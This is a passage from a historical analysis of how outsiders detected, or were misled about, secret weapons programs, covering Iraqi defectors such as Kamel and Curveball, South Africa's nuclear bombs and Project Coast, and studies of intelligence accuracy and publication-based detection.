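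Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's military industries. His defection to Jordan had its greatest effect before he spoke to the inspectors, because Iraq evidently expected him to tell them everything. Within a week Iraq invited UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, back to Baghdad and blamed Kamel for hiding information from the inspectors and his own government. On 17 August it admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later an Iraqi general suggested that Ekeus stop at Kamel's farm on the way to the airfield. In a locked chicken house there, Ekeus's team found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents.

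Ekeus and an IAEA official, Maurizio Zifferero, interviewed Kamel in Amman on the evening of 22 August, and UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995) summarizes the conversation. By then Iraq had disclosed much of what they wanted to ask about, which made the interview a weaker check. For example, when Kamel said there had been "very few" biological warheads, Ekeus asked "25?" and Kamel said yes, but he might also have agreed to 20.

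Kamel corrected some false Iraqi claims. Iraq had said that its centrifuge work took place at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors knew well. He told them the real centre was at Rashdiya and that Iraq had named Tuwaitha to divert attention. He also said that Iraq was still hiding two missile launchers, along with blueprints and computer disks.

Kamel was wrong or untruthful on other points. When Zifferero mentioned that Iraq had admitted to a crash project, begun after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, to make a bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards, Kamel said this was "not true". Iraq had apparently made the admission because it feared what he would say. The IAEA found that Iraq had diverted no fuel, but it treated the project as real and judged that it could have shortened Iraq's path to a bomb. Kamel also said that Iraq had ended its work on VX, a nerve agent, after the war with Iran.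 UNSCOM concluded from documents and Iraqi admissions that the work had continued until December 1990.

His most important statement was that no weapons remained, only some blueprints and moulds for missile parts. When asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and agents, he answered "nothing remained", and said Iraq had destroyed them after inspections began. He said he had personally ordered the destruction of all the chemical weapons.

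Kamel was senior enough to know this. He also wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein, and a frightening story about hidden stocks would have helped him more. But Iraq was blaming him for the concealment, so he had a reason to claim that he had got rid of everything.

The inspectors couldn't easily check because Iraq had destroyed weapons secretly in 1991, without the required UN observers, and had then lied about the amounts. It claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles rather than the actual 83 to hide the fact that it was building its own engines. In October 1995 the United Nations report still could not rule out remaining stocks of VX. This was reasonable, because one interview should have made hidden weapons seem less likely but couldn't replace an account of what Iraq had made and what had happened to it.

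American leaders used Kamel's defection much more selectively. President Bush in October 2002 and Secretary of State Colin Powell in February 2003 cited it as proof of how much Iraq had hidden. Neither mentioned that Kamel had also said the weapons were gone. FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed* describes how *Newsweek* reported Kamel's statement in its issue of 3 March 2003, less than three weeks before the invasion. Kamel had returned to Iraq in 1996, and the regime had him killed within days.

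After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and questioned its scientists. Its 2004 report supported nearly all of Kamel's account. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks and ended its nuclear program in 1991, and that it appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992.

### Khidir Hamza

Zifferero also showed Kamel one page of a document about the nuclear program that someone had faxed to the inspectors in April 1995. Kamel called it a forgery. Zifferero agreed and linked it to Khidir Hamza, a physicist who had left Iraq in 1994. Kamel called Hamza "a professional liar" who had been useless at his job and was always looking for promotion.

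People have cited that remark against Hamza ever since, but it proves little. Nobody at the meeting showed that he had written the document, and Kamel was a questionable witness with old grudges. Hamza's later public statements can be checked and are a better reason for doubt. He published a memoir, *Saddam's Bombmaker*, in 2000 and became a regular guest on American television. In July 2002 he told a Senate committee that Iraq had enough uranium to make three nuclear weapons by 2005.

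Hamza had worked on nuclear weapons in the 1980s, but he described Iraq's program as if it hadn't changed since he knew it. By Kamel's account, he had moved to Baghdad University before he left the country. He had no direct knowledge of anything after 1994. The IAEA already knew about the uranium he was counting and had sealed it. Iraq would also have needed a working enrichment plant to make bombs from it, and the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had none.

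### Curveball

The most damaging witness was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, a chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. American intelligence gave him the code name Curveball. He told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq had built mobile laboratories to produce germ weapons. The BND passed almost 100 reports to the Americans but did not let them question him.

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them. Until then they had said only that it could have such weapons. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a presidential commission under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, found that the judgment on biological weapons rested mainly on Curveball. It also found that the Pentagon service that distributed his reports had not tried to establish whether he was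 reliable.

Powell cited the mobile laboratories in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, and that claim too came mainly from Curveball, according to the National Security Archive. Powell described the source as an eyewitness who had been present when the agents were made. Five senior BND officials told Drogin and Goetz of the *Los Angeles Times* that Curveball had never claimed to have produced germ weapons or seen anyone else do it, and that they had warned the Americans. The officials had their own reputations to protect, but if they were right, some of the exaggeration happened after his story left Germany.

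Some CIA officers suspected Curveball. One told the commission that he had warned John McLaughlin, the agency's deputy director, that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin replied, "Oh, my! I hope that's not true." The officer said he also warned the director, George Tenet, by telephone around midnight before the speech. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that Tenet and McLaughlin said they did not remember these warnings.

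There was also physical evidence against Curveball. He had described where trucks went in and out of a site near Baghdad, but satellite pictures showed a wall in the way. According to the commission, analysts decided that Iraq had put up the wall to deceive them. That explanation would have made it difficult for any picture to count against his story.

The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and rejected his account. By then, investigators had learned that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, when he claimed to have started work on the trucks. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam Hussein. The Arms Control Association reports that the commission judged the intelligence community "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons.

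### When a defector's story held up

A search is a good test of a defector's story if it could show the story to be false. The engineer of 1991 named places, and he would have lost most of his credibility if inspectors had found nothing there. Pasechnik's and Alibek's claims about Soviet germ laboratories also led to buildings that outsiders eventually entered. Curveball described factories on trucks, which could be moved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a real factory at a known address but only a 10% chance of finding one on a truck. If they search and find nothing, the odds that the fixed factory exists fall to a tenth of what they were, while the odds for the mobile one hardly change. A story about trucks may be true, but it should require much better evidence from other sources, because an unsuccessful search does little to discredit it.

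Analysts seem to have treated weaker tests as confirmation. The commission's report said that analysts had "replicated" Curveball's laboratories. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist, concluded that nobody had built or tested anything. The analysts had only made drawings. Even a working replica would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible, not that Iraq had one.

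Several witnesses are better than one only if they are independent and honest. Another source seemed to support Curveball's claims about the mobile laboratories, but American intelligence had already identified that source as a fabricator in 2002. That source's reports stayed in circulation anyway, according to the commission's findings on OnTheIssues.

A witness's closeness to the facts matters more than his rank. Kamel outranked everyone else who talked, and he was reliable on decisions he had made, such as the order to destroy weapons, but he could not remember the names of the diseases his scientists had studied. The Butler Review, a British inquiry that reported in July 2004, found the same problem among the agents of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. One of MI6's main sources reported with authority on some subjects but passed on hearsay about others. The review also found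 serious flaws in reports about Iraq's production of biological agents, which came from Curveball and reached Britain through another country's intelligence service.

Motives are harder to use, because every defector needs a refuge and has a reason to seem important, including the ones who told the truth. An analyst who rejected anyone with something to gain would have rejected the engineer of 1991 too. A more useful question is whether the witness gains from this particular claim. In 2002 an Iraqi exile could expect much more attention in Washington for saying that the weapons existed than for saying they didn't. The Butler Review noted that two of MI6's main sources still seemed reliable after the war, and that their reports had been less worrying than those from the sources now in doubt.

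## What exposed South Africa's small nuclear program?

South Africa built six atomic bombs with a workforce of a few hundred people. By the 1980s most outside analysts believed the program existed, mainly because South Africa would not let anyone inspect an enrichment plant and a Soviet satellite had photographed a test site. They did not know how many bombs there were or how they worked, and the government dismantled the bombs in secret in 1990 and 1991. There is no sign that missing papers or missing scientists exposed the nuclear program at the time, or Project Coast, South Africa's secret chemical and biological program of the same years.

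### A few hundred people

The most detailed staffing figures come from the Institute for Science and International Security's *South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (1994), for which David Albright interviewed many of the officials involved. In the early 1980s the program employed about 100 people at Circle, a building near Pretoria where the state arms company, Armscor, made the bombs. About 40 of them worked directly on weapons, though only 20 built the devices, and the other 60 or so were administrators and security staff. By 1989 the workforce had reached 300, about half of whom worked on weapons.

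*South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) gives higher totals, taken from trade press articles, of about 1,000 people over the life of the program and about 400 at its peak. The difference may come from staff at the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that enriched the uranium and made the first device.

None of these accounts gives the number of people who knew what the work was for. Everyone at Circle needed a top secret clearance, and only participants could enter the building, so most of its staff could probably work out the purpose. People outside the building may not have known, even if they were much closer to the work than any foreign observer. In 1972 and 1973 a small team developed parts of a bomb at Somchem, an explosives and propellant plant near Cape Town, and an Armscor official later doubted that even the plant's managers knew what the team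 was doing. A cautious estimate is therefore that at least the 40 weapons workers of the early 1980s knew, and possibly several hundred people by the end of the program.

The program was also cheap. Stumpf (1995), who ran the Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, put the total cost at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million. The Office of Technology Assessment had expected a clandestine program to cost far more. South Africa saved money by choosing a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, as the Hiroshima bomb did. The design wastes uranium, but it is simple enough that engineers can trust it without a nuclear test.

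### Peaceful explosions

In the 1960s the United States openly studied the use of nuclear explosions for mining and excavation, under a program called Plowshare. South Africa had a large mining industry and plenty of uranium, and in 1969 its Atomic Energy Board set up a committee on the subject. In 1971 the minister of mines approved secret research on an explosive device. The chairman of the board's successor, the Atomic Energy Corporation, later said that only three engineers had worked on the ballistics and the early theory of implosion.

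Officials disagree about when the program's purpose became military. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) dates the change to 1974, when the prime minister approved a limited deterrent, while Stumpf says the program was officially peaceful until about 1977. But even Stumpf says it was top secret throughout, which he attributes to the sensitivity of the enrichment work and the hostile reaction to India's nuclear explosion in 1974.

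An open subject had therefore become a secret one, as fission had in America in 1940. But nobody noticed the change as Flerov had then, and it is hard to see what they could have noticed. The early South African work consisted of reading foreign publications, so there was no regular series of papers to stop. Three engineers could also move to secret work without leaving a gap in any journal. By the mid-1970s peaceful nuclear explosions were going out of favour, which would have explained a loss of interest anyway.

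Training abroad was also weak evidence of a weapons program. In the 1950s and 1960s South Africa sent nuclear staff to Europe and the United States, and the Americans supplied a research reactor, which started up in 1965 under IAEA safeguards. A country that wanted only nuclear power would have done the same, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

By 1970 so many organizations and people knew about the enrichment project that the government decided it could not be kept secret. The prime minister, John Vorster, announced it to Parliament that July as a peaceful venture. From then on, many foreigners suspected the real purpose of the pilot plant, known as the Y-Plant, and South Africa's refusal to accept inspections there made them more suspicious. But nobody outside knew when the plant began to produce highly enriched uranium, or how much it produced.

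### The Kalahari shafts

The Atomic Energy Board had two test shafts dug at Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert. They were 385 and 216 metres deep. According to Barletta and Ellington, a Soviet satellite discovered the shafts on 30 July 1977. A second satellite made four more passes over the site, and by 6 August the Soviet Union had warned the United States. American intelligence quickly confirmed the find. On 28 August the *Washington Post* quoted an American official who was "99 percent certain" that South Africa was preparing an atomic test.

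He was right about the purpose of the site but probably wrong about what was coming next. South African officials say they planned a "cold" test that August, with a dummy core and no nuclear explosion. The production record supports their account, because the Y-Plant produced its first small quantity of highly enriched uranium only in January 1978. The satellite pictures showed how far the digging had progressed, but not the enrichment of uranium, which was the slowest part of the program.

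After the superpowers revealed what they had found, Western governments pressed South Africa not to test. They included France, which was about to supply it with two power reactors. The disclosure stopped a test, and South Africa abandoned the site within weeks, but it continued the program. The main effect on the program was tighter security. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who later inspected the program for the IAEA, writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that the embarrassed government took the weapons work away from the scientists who had let the site be seen and gave it to Armscor.

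### A naval officer and a double flash

The Soviets may have had other evidence before the satellite passed over. Commodore Dieter Gerhardt, who commanded the naval dockyard at Simon's Town, near Cape Town, spied for Soviet military intelligence for about twenty years. He told Albright that a Russian had described to him a 1976 meeting where the Soviets showed the Americans evidence of the South African program and asked for help in stopping it. The Russians mentioned a military strike on the Y-Plant as one option, but the Americans rejected it.

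If this is true, Moscow knew about the program at least a year before the Kalahari discovery. But Gerhardt had not attended the meeting and was repeating what a Russian had told him about it. It is also unclear where the Soviet evidence came from, and some of it could have come from Gerhardt himself. He stayed in his post and reported in secret, so he was neither a defector nor a whistleblower. A Soviet defector gave him away, and the FBI arrested him in New York in 1983. Armscor had finished its first device only the year before, so he could have told Moscow very little about the later arsenal.

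On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light near the southern tip of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere flashes twice because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. American officials estimated that a bomb of 2 to 4 kilotons could have caused the signal, and South Africa was the main suspect. President Carter appointed a panel of outside scientists, who concluded in 1980 that the signal probably did not come from a nuclear explosion, though they did not rule one out. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and two government laboratories disagreed.

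Stumpf says that South Africa had nothing to do with the flash. His best argument is that the country's first device received its uranium only in November 1979, after the flash. A test would also have used up about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA later found that South Africa's stock was consistent with what the plant could have made. This is good evidence against a South African bomb, but it doesn't rule out another country's. The Nuclear Museum considers a joint test with Israel most likely, because South Africa didn't have enough uranium of its own. Nobody has confirmed that, and because of the flash, outsiders in the 1980s disputed whether South Africa had already tested a bomb.

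### What outsiders believed in the 1980s

Most government and private analysts in the 1980s assumed that South Africa had a weapons program, according to Dan Smith, the director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in his preface to Kelley's study. International bodies were more careful. In September 1984 an IAEA meeting said it was "alarmed" that South Africa's uninspected plants gave it the capability to produce material for weapons, according to South African History Online's *28 September 1984*. In 1990 Cobb, an American army major, still titled a paper *Does South Africa Have a Nuclear Bomb in Its Basement?* Cobb (1990) complained of the confusion that South Africa's denials caused. By then the government had already decided to give up its bombs.

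American intelligence knew more than this. A partly declassified 1983 report dated the start of the weapons program to 1973 and said that scientists had orders to develop gun-type, implosion and thermonuclear designs. The released version omits its sources. But the National Security Archive, which published more than thirty American documents on the subject in 2006, concluded that the intelligence agencies had failed to penetrate the secrecy around the program.

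Albright's report for the Institute for Science and International Security calls the Circle site "essentially invisible" to intelligence agencies. Armscor built it inside a large vehicle-testing ground, several minutes' drive from the main gate. The only sign at the turning read "Workshop", and a bank of earth hid the site from a nearby road. The managers refused to put advanced communications equipment on the roof in case it attracted attention, and shipments of uranium scrap went out at night.

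The staff were hard to notice too. Kelley describes them as mechanical and aerospace engineers who did not understand physics. They moved from one part of a secretive arms industry to another, and few of them would have been publishing on nuclear subjects. The war in Angola and the arms embargo gave the industry other reasons to recruit engineers quietly. The IAEA had removed South Africa from its board in 1977 and excluded it from its General Conference in 1979, so foreigners could not infer anything from its absence there.

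An analyst who assumed the worst would have overestimated the arsenal. Armscor completed a prototype in 1982, but a dummy test at about that time revealed a serious safety defect in the mechanism. The IAEA dates the first properly qualified bomb to August 1987, and Kelley says that most of the usable ones came in 1988 and 1989. Stumpf says the bombs followed the prototype "at an orderly pace", which is hard to reconcile with a gap of more than four years. Even a senior insider like Stumpf, who was better placed than almost anyone to know, can make a program's history sound more orderly than it was.

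Uncertainty also suited the government. Its strategy was first to neither confirm nor deny having the bomb, then to tell the United States privately if a threat became serious enough, and finally to test one publicly. In the late 1980s Armscor returned to the Kalahari to check that a shaft was still usable. It put a shed over the shaft, took the water away in containers and had the military practise shooting nearby as cover. Some officials believe that foreign intelligence saw the shed anyway and that this persuaded the West to press for a Cuban withdrawal from Angola, though the evidence for the second claim is mainly their own belief.

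### Taking the bombs apart in secret

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and ordered the end of the program within months. Workers began dismantling the first bomb in July 1990, and the last of the uranium went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation on 5 September 1991. By then South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection. South Africa had to declare the nuclear material it possessed, but not what it had used the material for.

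People living nearby noticed at least one sign of the dismantling. Armscor moved the uranium at night, and at first it had military guards patrol the road. Residents became curious, and one demanded to know what was happening, so Armscor removed the guards.

The uranium exposed the program. When IAEA inspectors arrived in November 1991, they found a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal and suspected that it came from bombs. Western intelligence agencies told them about Building 5000, an isolated site where South Africa had once tested a bomb core by briefly starting a chain reaction. The IAEA kept its suspicions confidential, but newspapers soon reported the stockpile, and in late 1992 the African National Congress began pressing the government to explain it. De Klerk acknowledged this pressure when he announced on 24 March 1993 that South Africa had built six bombs and destroyed them.

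### How the IAEA checked the story

De Klerk invited the IAEA to check his account. The inspectors couldn't count bombs that no longer existed, so they had to work out how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had ever made and see whether all of it was still there. For any enrichment plant, the uranium-235 has to balance:

$$\text{uranium-235 fed in} = \text{uranium-235 in the product} + \text{uranium-235 in the waste} + \text{losses}$$

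If a government hides some of the product, the right-hand side comes out too small. In practice, the waste makes this shortfall hard to detect. The Y-Plant had filled more than 270 cylinders with depleted uranium, and together they contained far more uranium-235 than the bombs did. Because the material was worth so little, nobody had analysed it precisely. To use invented numbers, if the cylinders held 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235, a 5% measurement error would be 50 kilograms, about as much as in one bomb.

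The first calculation showed a discrepancy, so the inspectors also estimated what the plant could have produced. They used thousands of operating records that showed when it had run, when it had stood idle and how much uranium had been consumed by chemical reactions. In September 1993 the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount was consistent with both the uranium fed in and the plant's capacity. This careful wording leaves room for normal errors in old records.

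The inspectors then traced the uranium to Armscor and back, using transfer records that showed all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had returned. For the bombs, they compared the construction log books with handwritten lists from the dismantling and matched the identification numbers on surviving parts. They also visited every site they asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed, and watched workers fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and concrete.

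Former staff explained how all this was connected. Kelley conducted the interviews that involved bomb designs, because he was the only IAEA employee with the necessary clearance. Most of his team had spent almost two years inspecting Iraq and expected to be lied to, but within a day or two they found the South Africans cooperative. By agreement, the inspectors could not ask who had supplied the program from abroad or how the military would have delivered the bombs.

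The account still has gaps. Staff regarded natural and depleted uranium as ordinary metal, so nobody recorded how much went into experimental devices. Nobody recorded how they dismantled the demonstration device either. The government finished destroying its weapons documents the day before de Klerk's speech, and South African History Online estimates that 12,000 were lost. The IAEA then lost most of its own detailed records of the visits, and a clerk destroyed some of those that had turned up again. The checks on the uranium are the strongest part of the account because false figures would have had to match thousands of daily records and the material itself. There was no comparable check on the staff's descriptions of motives and strategy.

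### Project Coast

The South African military set up Project Coast in 1981 under Wouter Basson, an army doctor, although the country had joined the treaty banning biological weapons. The scientists worked for companies that looked private. Delta G Scientific made chemical agents, and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories worked with poisons and dangerous microbes while also doing ordinary commercial research. A chemist or vet who joined one of them did not disappear, since he had a normal employer and address. Nobody would have been surprised that a company scientist published little.

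The companies hid the work well enough that most of what the public knows about it came out after the program had ended. De Klerk began to close it down in 1990. American and British officials intervened in 1994, when they feared that Libya or another state might obtain the know-how. Basson's visits to Libya added to that fear, so his travel was a useful sign that the knowledge might spread, though not of the original program.

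In 1997 police arrested Basson for allegedly selling ecstasy, and investigators found trunks full of project documents. The following year several of the scientists testified before the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which was investigating crimes of the apartheid period. Schalk van Rensburg, a former director at Roodeplaat, said that the laboratory often received requests for poisons that would make a murder look like a natural death. More witnesses testified at Basson's criminal trial, which began in 1999. He denied wrongdoing, and the court acquitted him in 2002. The acquittal leaves his personal guilt in dispute, but the documents and the scientists' testimony establish that the companies were fronts for a weapons program.

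## How reliable were these signs across the cases?

The table compares eight real programs with one that never existed, the Iraqi germ laboratories on trucks that Curveball made up.

| Program | Silence | Disappearance | Testimony | When outsiders noticed | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Gap in American fission papers from mid-1940 | Physicists left for Los Alamos | None from defectors | Flerov noticed the gap by April 1942; no sign that Germany noticed the departures | Stolen documents, then Hiroshima |
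| German bomb program | Began with the war, so worth little | Very little: most physicists kept lecturing | A British spy at a scientific publisher | At the time | Captured papers, equipment and scientists |
| Soviet bomb | Almost total, so worth little | German specialists, traced through letters | Germans who defected or came home | At the time | Calcium shipments; debris from the 1949 test |
| Soviet biological weapons | No known role | No known role | Pasechnik in 1989, Alibek in 1992 | About 15 years after Biopreparat began | Visits to the institutes and to Stepnogorsk |
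| Iraqi calutrons | No known role | Jafar's absence in 1980 had another cause | An engineer in 1991 | Nearly ten years after the work began | Parts and documents that inspectors found |
| Iraqi biological weapons | No known role | No known role | Kamel in 1995 | Before Kamel defected | Imports of growth medium; Iraq's admissions |
| Iraqi mobile laboratories (invented) | None | None | Curveball | Believed at the time | The CIA rejected his story in 2004; he confessed in 2011 |
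| South African bombs | No known role | No known role | Possibly a naval officer spying for Moscow | Suspected from the 1970s, through the enrichment plant and test site | De Klerk's announcement; uranium records |
| Project Coast | No known role | No known role | Scientists who testified in 1998 | Mostly after the program ended | Project documents |

A publication gap helped a foreigner recognise only one of the eight real programs, the Manhattan Project, and that gap opened two years before the Army took charge. Testimony did better, giving Western governments their first clear account of both Biopreparat and the Iraqi calutrons, though only after those programs had been running for years. But testimony was also the source of the false claims about laboratories that helped to start a war.

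Disappearances were most useful to people who already knew whom to look for. Analysts could follow the German scientists in the Soviet Union because they knew the scientists' names, and Peierls could check the lecture lists because he knew who mattered in German physics. He based his inference on physicists who had stayed where they were, and it was probably the best anyone drew from scientists' movements.

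In every real case, documents, materials or a government's own admission settled the matter. Popular versions tend to leave out that the government Flerov wrote to already had a stolen British report, and that Iraq admitted to its biological program five weeks before Kamel left Baghdad.

Small programs such as South Africa's were hard to notice through their people because they had so few. The Soviet biological program was huge, but its civilian cover hid its people just as well.

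Centralization may also help explain the contrast between Germany and the Soviet Union. According to Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that American intelligence succeeded against Germany because Groves controlled all of it, and failed against the Soviet Union because the effort was less centralized. But the two countries also differed in what they let outsiders see. Germany went on printing its lecture lists during the war, while the Soviet Union made nearly all unfinished research secret. With so little evidence about the Soviet program, Americans relied on their assumptions. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that Groves expected the Soviets to take 20 years to build a bomb and that President Truman thought they would "never" match the American achievement.

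### How often intelligence agencies were right

These cases are too few, and too famous, to give a success rate. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, and Adam Mount compared American estimates with what foreign nuclear programs had achieved in a larger sample of cases. They published the final version in 2014 as "Misestimation". An earlier conference paper, "Misunderestimation" (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states that have probably tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States overestimated programs much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. It tested explanations based on policy, culture, organizations and institutions, and attributed the errors to policy more than to the others.

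Koch, in *Weapons grade*, a magazine profile of Montgomery, puts the number of overestimates at nine out of 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. The North Korean case shows that such a count can be unreliable. In 2010 Montgomery doubted the American warnings about uranium enrichment there because they had become more ominous as relations worsened. That November, North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. The warnings may still have exaggerated how far the work had got by 2002, but North Korea had an enrichment program by 2010.

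Other researchers have judged the agencies much more favorably. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined nearly 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% of the testable ones were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but highly accurate in the 1960s, and Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures.

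Alex Bollfrass, a researcher at Harvard, compared American, British, and East and West German estimates from the Cold War. He writes in Good Authority that the American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time and the German ones half the time. He also found that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates, the reverse of Montgomery and Mount's result.

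Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. Montgomery and Mount looked at countries that had probably tried to build a bomb. Miller and Bollfrass counted individual assessments, so a dozen correct assessments that the same country didn't want a bomb could count as a dozen successes. If 95 out of 100 assessments concern countries without a program, an agency that always answers "no program" will be right 95% of the time and miss every program that exists. Nothing suggests that American analysts worked this way, but a high score doesn't rule it out.

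Even a single prediction can be hard to judge. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, describes a 1969 British report that predicted India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India exploded its first device five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct. But British intelligence had also promised at least six months' warning of a full test, with an exception for a mere demonstration, and ministers got no such warning. Whether that was a failure depends on how seriously one takes the exception.

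The same study found that the agencies did not habitually inflate the danger unless they expected an arms race, and that more information about a country's intentions did not by itself make them more accurate. Bollfrass found that larger and more complex programs led to worse assessments. A large program should leave more traces, but these can reveal that it exists without showing how far it has got. The CIA, for example, found Riehl's factory at Elektrostal and still expected the Soviet bomb in 1953.

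Political leaders can also ignore a sign that analysts have read correctly. A project whose findings the CIA published looked at past cases and concluded that, at least as often as not, policymakers ignored or played down timely and persuasive intelligence because they had more urgent aims. A government's failure to stop a program is therefore weak evidence that it hadn't detected the program.

All these studies grade the agencies' final judgments, whatever evidence went into them, so they cannot show how often missing papers, missing scientists or a defector led an agency to the right answer.

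### Searching the papers that do appear

The IAEA uses scientific literature in its safeguards, which check whether states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It collects and analyses open papers systematically, according to Scher (2026) in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. In a talk reported by Tabirian (2015) in *IAEA, PNNL Discuss Analytical Models for Nonproliferation*, IAEA analyst Regine Schuler described software that extracts the author, title and affiliation from technical literature and looks for clusters of links.

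The papers are useful partly because inspectors can compare them with what a state has declared. States that have accepted the IAEA's additional protocol, a stricter inspection agreement introduced in 1997, must declare research related to the nuclear fuel cycle even when it uses no nuclear material. If an institute missing from a state's declaration publishes work on enrichment, inspectors can ask the state to explain. This works much better than looking for missing papers, because a published paper has authors, an address and a subject.

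Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, extends this to whole countries. A common method builds a network in which each author is a point and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. One measure of how central an author is to the network counts their co-authors. Another counts how often the author lies on the shortest path between two other people, which picks out those who connect groups that would otherwise have little contact. An analyst can then add the subjects of the papers. A metallurgist who starts writing with uranium chemists, for example, might deserve a closer look, although a power company could bring the same people together.

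Kas, Khadka and colleagues (2012), in *Analyzing scientific networks for nuclear capabilities assessment*, used network methods to study countries' nuclear capabilities and relations with one another. This kind of network map shows what a country's scientists know how to do, but it falls far short of showing that they are building a bomb. Chatterjee, Thomas and colleagues (2023), at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, put more emphasis on how influence in nuclear research changes over time, because measuring only who is central today can miss a recent shift.

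*Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications* (2024), another study from the same laboratory, asks whether papers can be used to predict that a research group will acquire or develop a nuclear technology. It acknowledges that detection usually comes after the fact, partly because analysts see only some of what a group does, and a group may be doing several things at once, which mixes up the signals. The data are also sparse and mostly unlabelled, meaning that few papers come with confirmation of what their authors were really working towards. This makes it hard to train a system or to find out how often it is wrong.

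NTI's *Signals in the Noise*, a report on using machine learning and public data to prevent nuclear proliferation, is more optimistic and suggests that evading detection may one day be impossible. Methods that depend on papers seem unlikely to reach that point, because a government can let its weapons scientists publish only harmless work, or recruit people who, like Alibek, have never published and so don't appear in any network built from papers.

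### What a test for gaps would involve

No published study seems to have tested whether gaps in publication reveal weapons programs, so nobody knows the false-alarm rate. A simple model at least gives an idea of the difficulty. If a scientist's papers appear at random at a steady average of $r$ a year, the chance of seeing none for $t$ years is:

$$P(\text{no papers}) = e^{-rt}$$

A scientist who averages two papers a year has about a 14% chance of publishing nothing in a given year and a 1.8% chance of publishing nothing for two years. An analyst who followed 10,000 such scientists for two years should therefore expect about 180 of them to publish nothing by chance. The analyst would have to wait 4.6 years for the chance to fall to 1 in 10,000 for each scientist, which is longer than the roughly three years between the Army's takeover of the Manhattan Project and the explosion of its first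 bomb.

A group that averages 20 papers a year reaches the same level of significance after five and a half months without one, so an analyst can learn much more, and much sooner, from a whole laboratory or subject than from one person. But real gaps would be more common than the model implies, because papers tend to come in bunches and scientists stop publishing for many reasons besides luck. Journals also take months to print accepted papers, which adds to the delay.

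A proper test would mix publication records from countries with known programs and countries that had none, without telling the people judging the gaps which were which. The false-alarm rate should be easier to measure than the detection rate, because there are thousands of innocent research groups to count. The detection rate would stay very uncertain, since even a complete archive would contain only about 25 national attempts to build a nuclear weapon, and several of those countries had published too little beforehand for anyone to notice a drop in output.

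### Programs that nobody found

These comparisons can't include programs that stayed secret. Most of the known programs were exposed by something other than missing papers or missing scientists. The United States used its bomb, Germany and Iraq lost wars, the Soviet Union collapsed and South Africa confessed. The list is therefore not just a selection of cases where the signs worked, which would have been the most serious bias. Historians who looked back for earlier signs usually found little. The comparisons are still biased towards governments that fell or chose to disclose their programs. A state that has kept both its government and its secret may also have been better at controlling its scientists, so these signs could be less reliable than the table suggests.

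Secrecy can also bias the record the other way. An intelligence service that found a program by counting papers would want to use the method again, and would have no reason to advertise it. More generally, Bollfrass argues that legislative inquiries and news investigations expose intelligence failures much more than ordinary competence.

Another problem is that hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. A reader today knows to look for plutonium in the *Physical Review* for 1941 and can see that the Berkeley papers are missing. In 1941, a reader who had never heard of plutonium would have had to notice the absence of one unnamed element among everything else that physicists weren't publishing. Hindsight can also make McMillan's move to radar work look like a sign of a bomb program.

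Dated documents help correct for this because they preserve people's mistakes. Campbell's 1941 article wrongly put Bohr at Princeton, while the undocumented story about Campbell's subscribers contains no such mistake.

### The American scare of 2026

In the spring of 2026 many Americans became convinced that scientists were vanishing. Hindustan Times' *The mystery deaths, disappearance of US nuclear scientists*, citing CNN, counted at least ten people with ties to sensitive nuclear or aerospace research who had died or disappeared in recent years. The FBI led a review, and the House Oversight Committee opened its own investigation. Its chairman, James Comer, said a coincidence was "very unlikely". The popular theory was foul play rather than recruitment into a secret program, but it relied on the same kind of inference from missing people.

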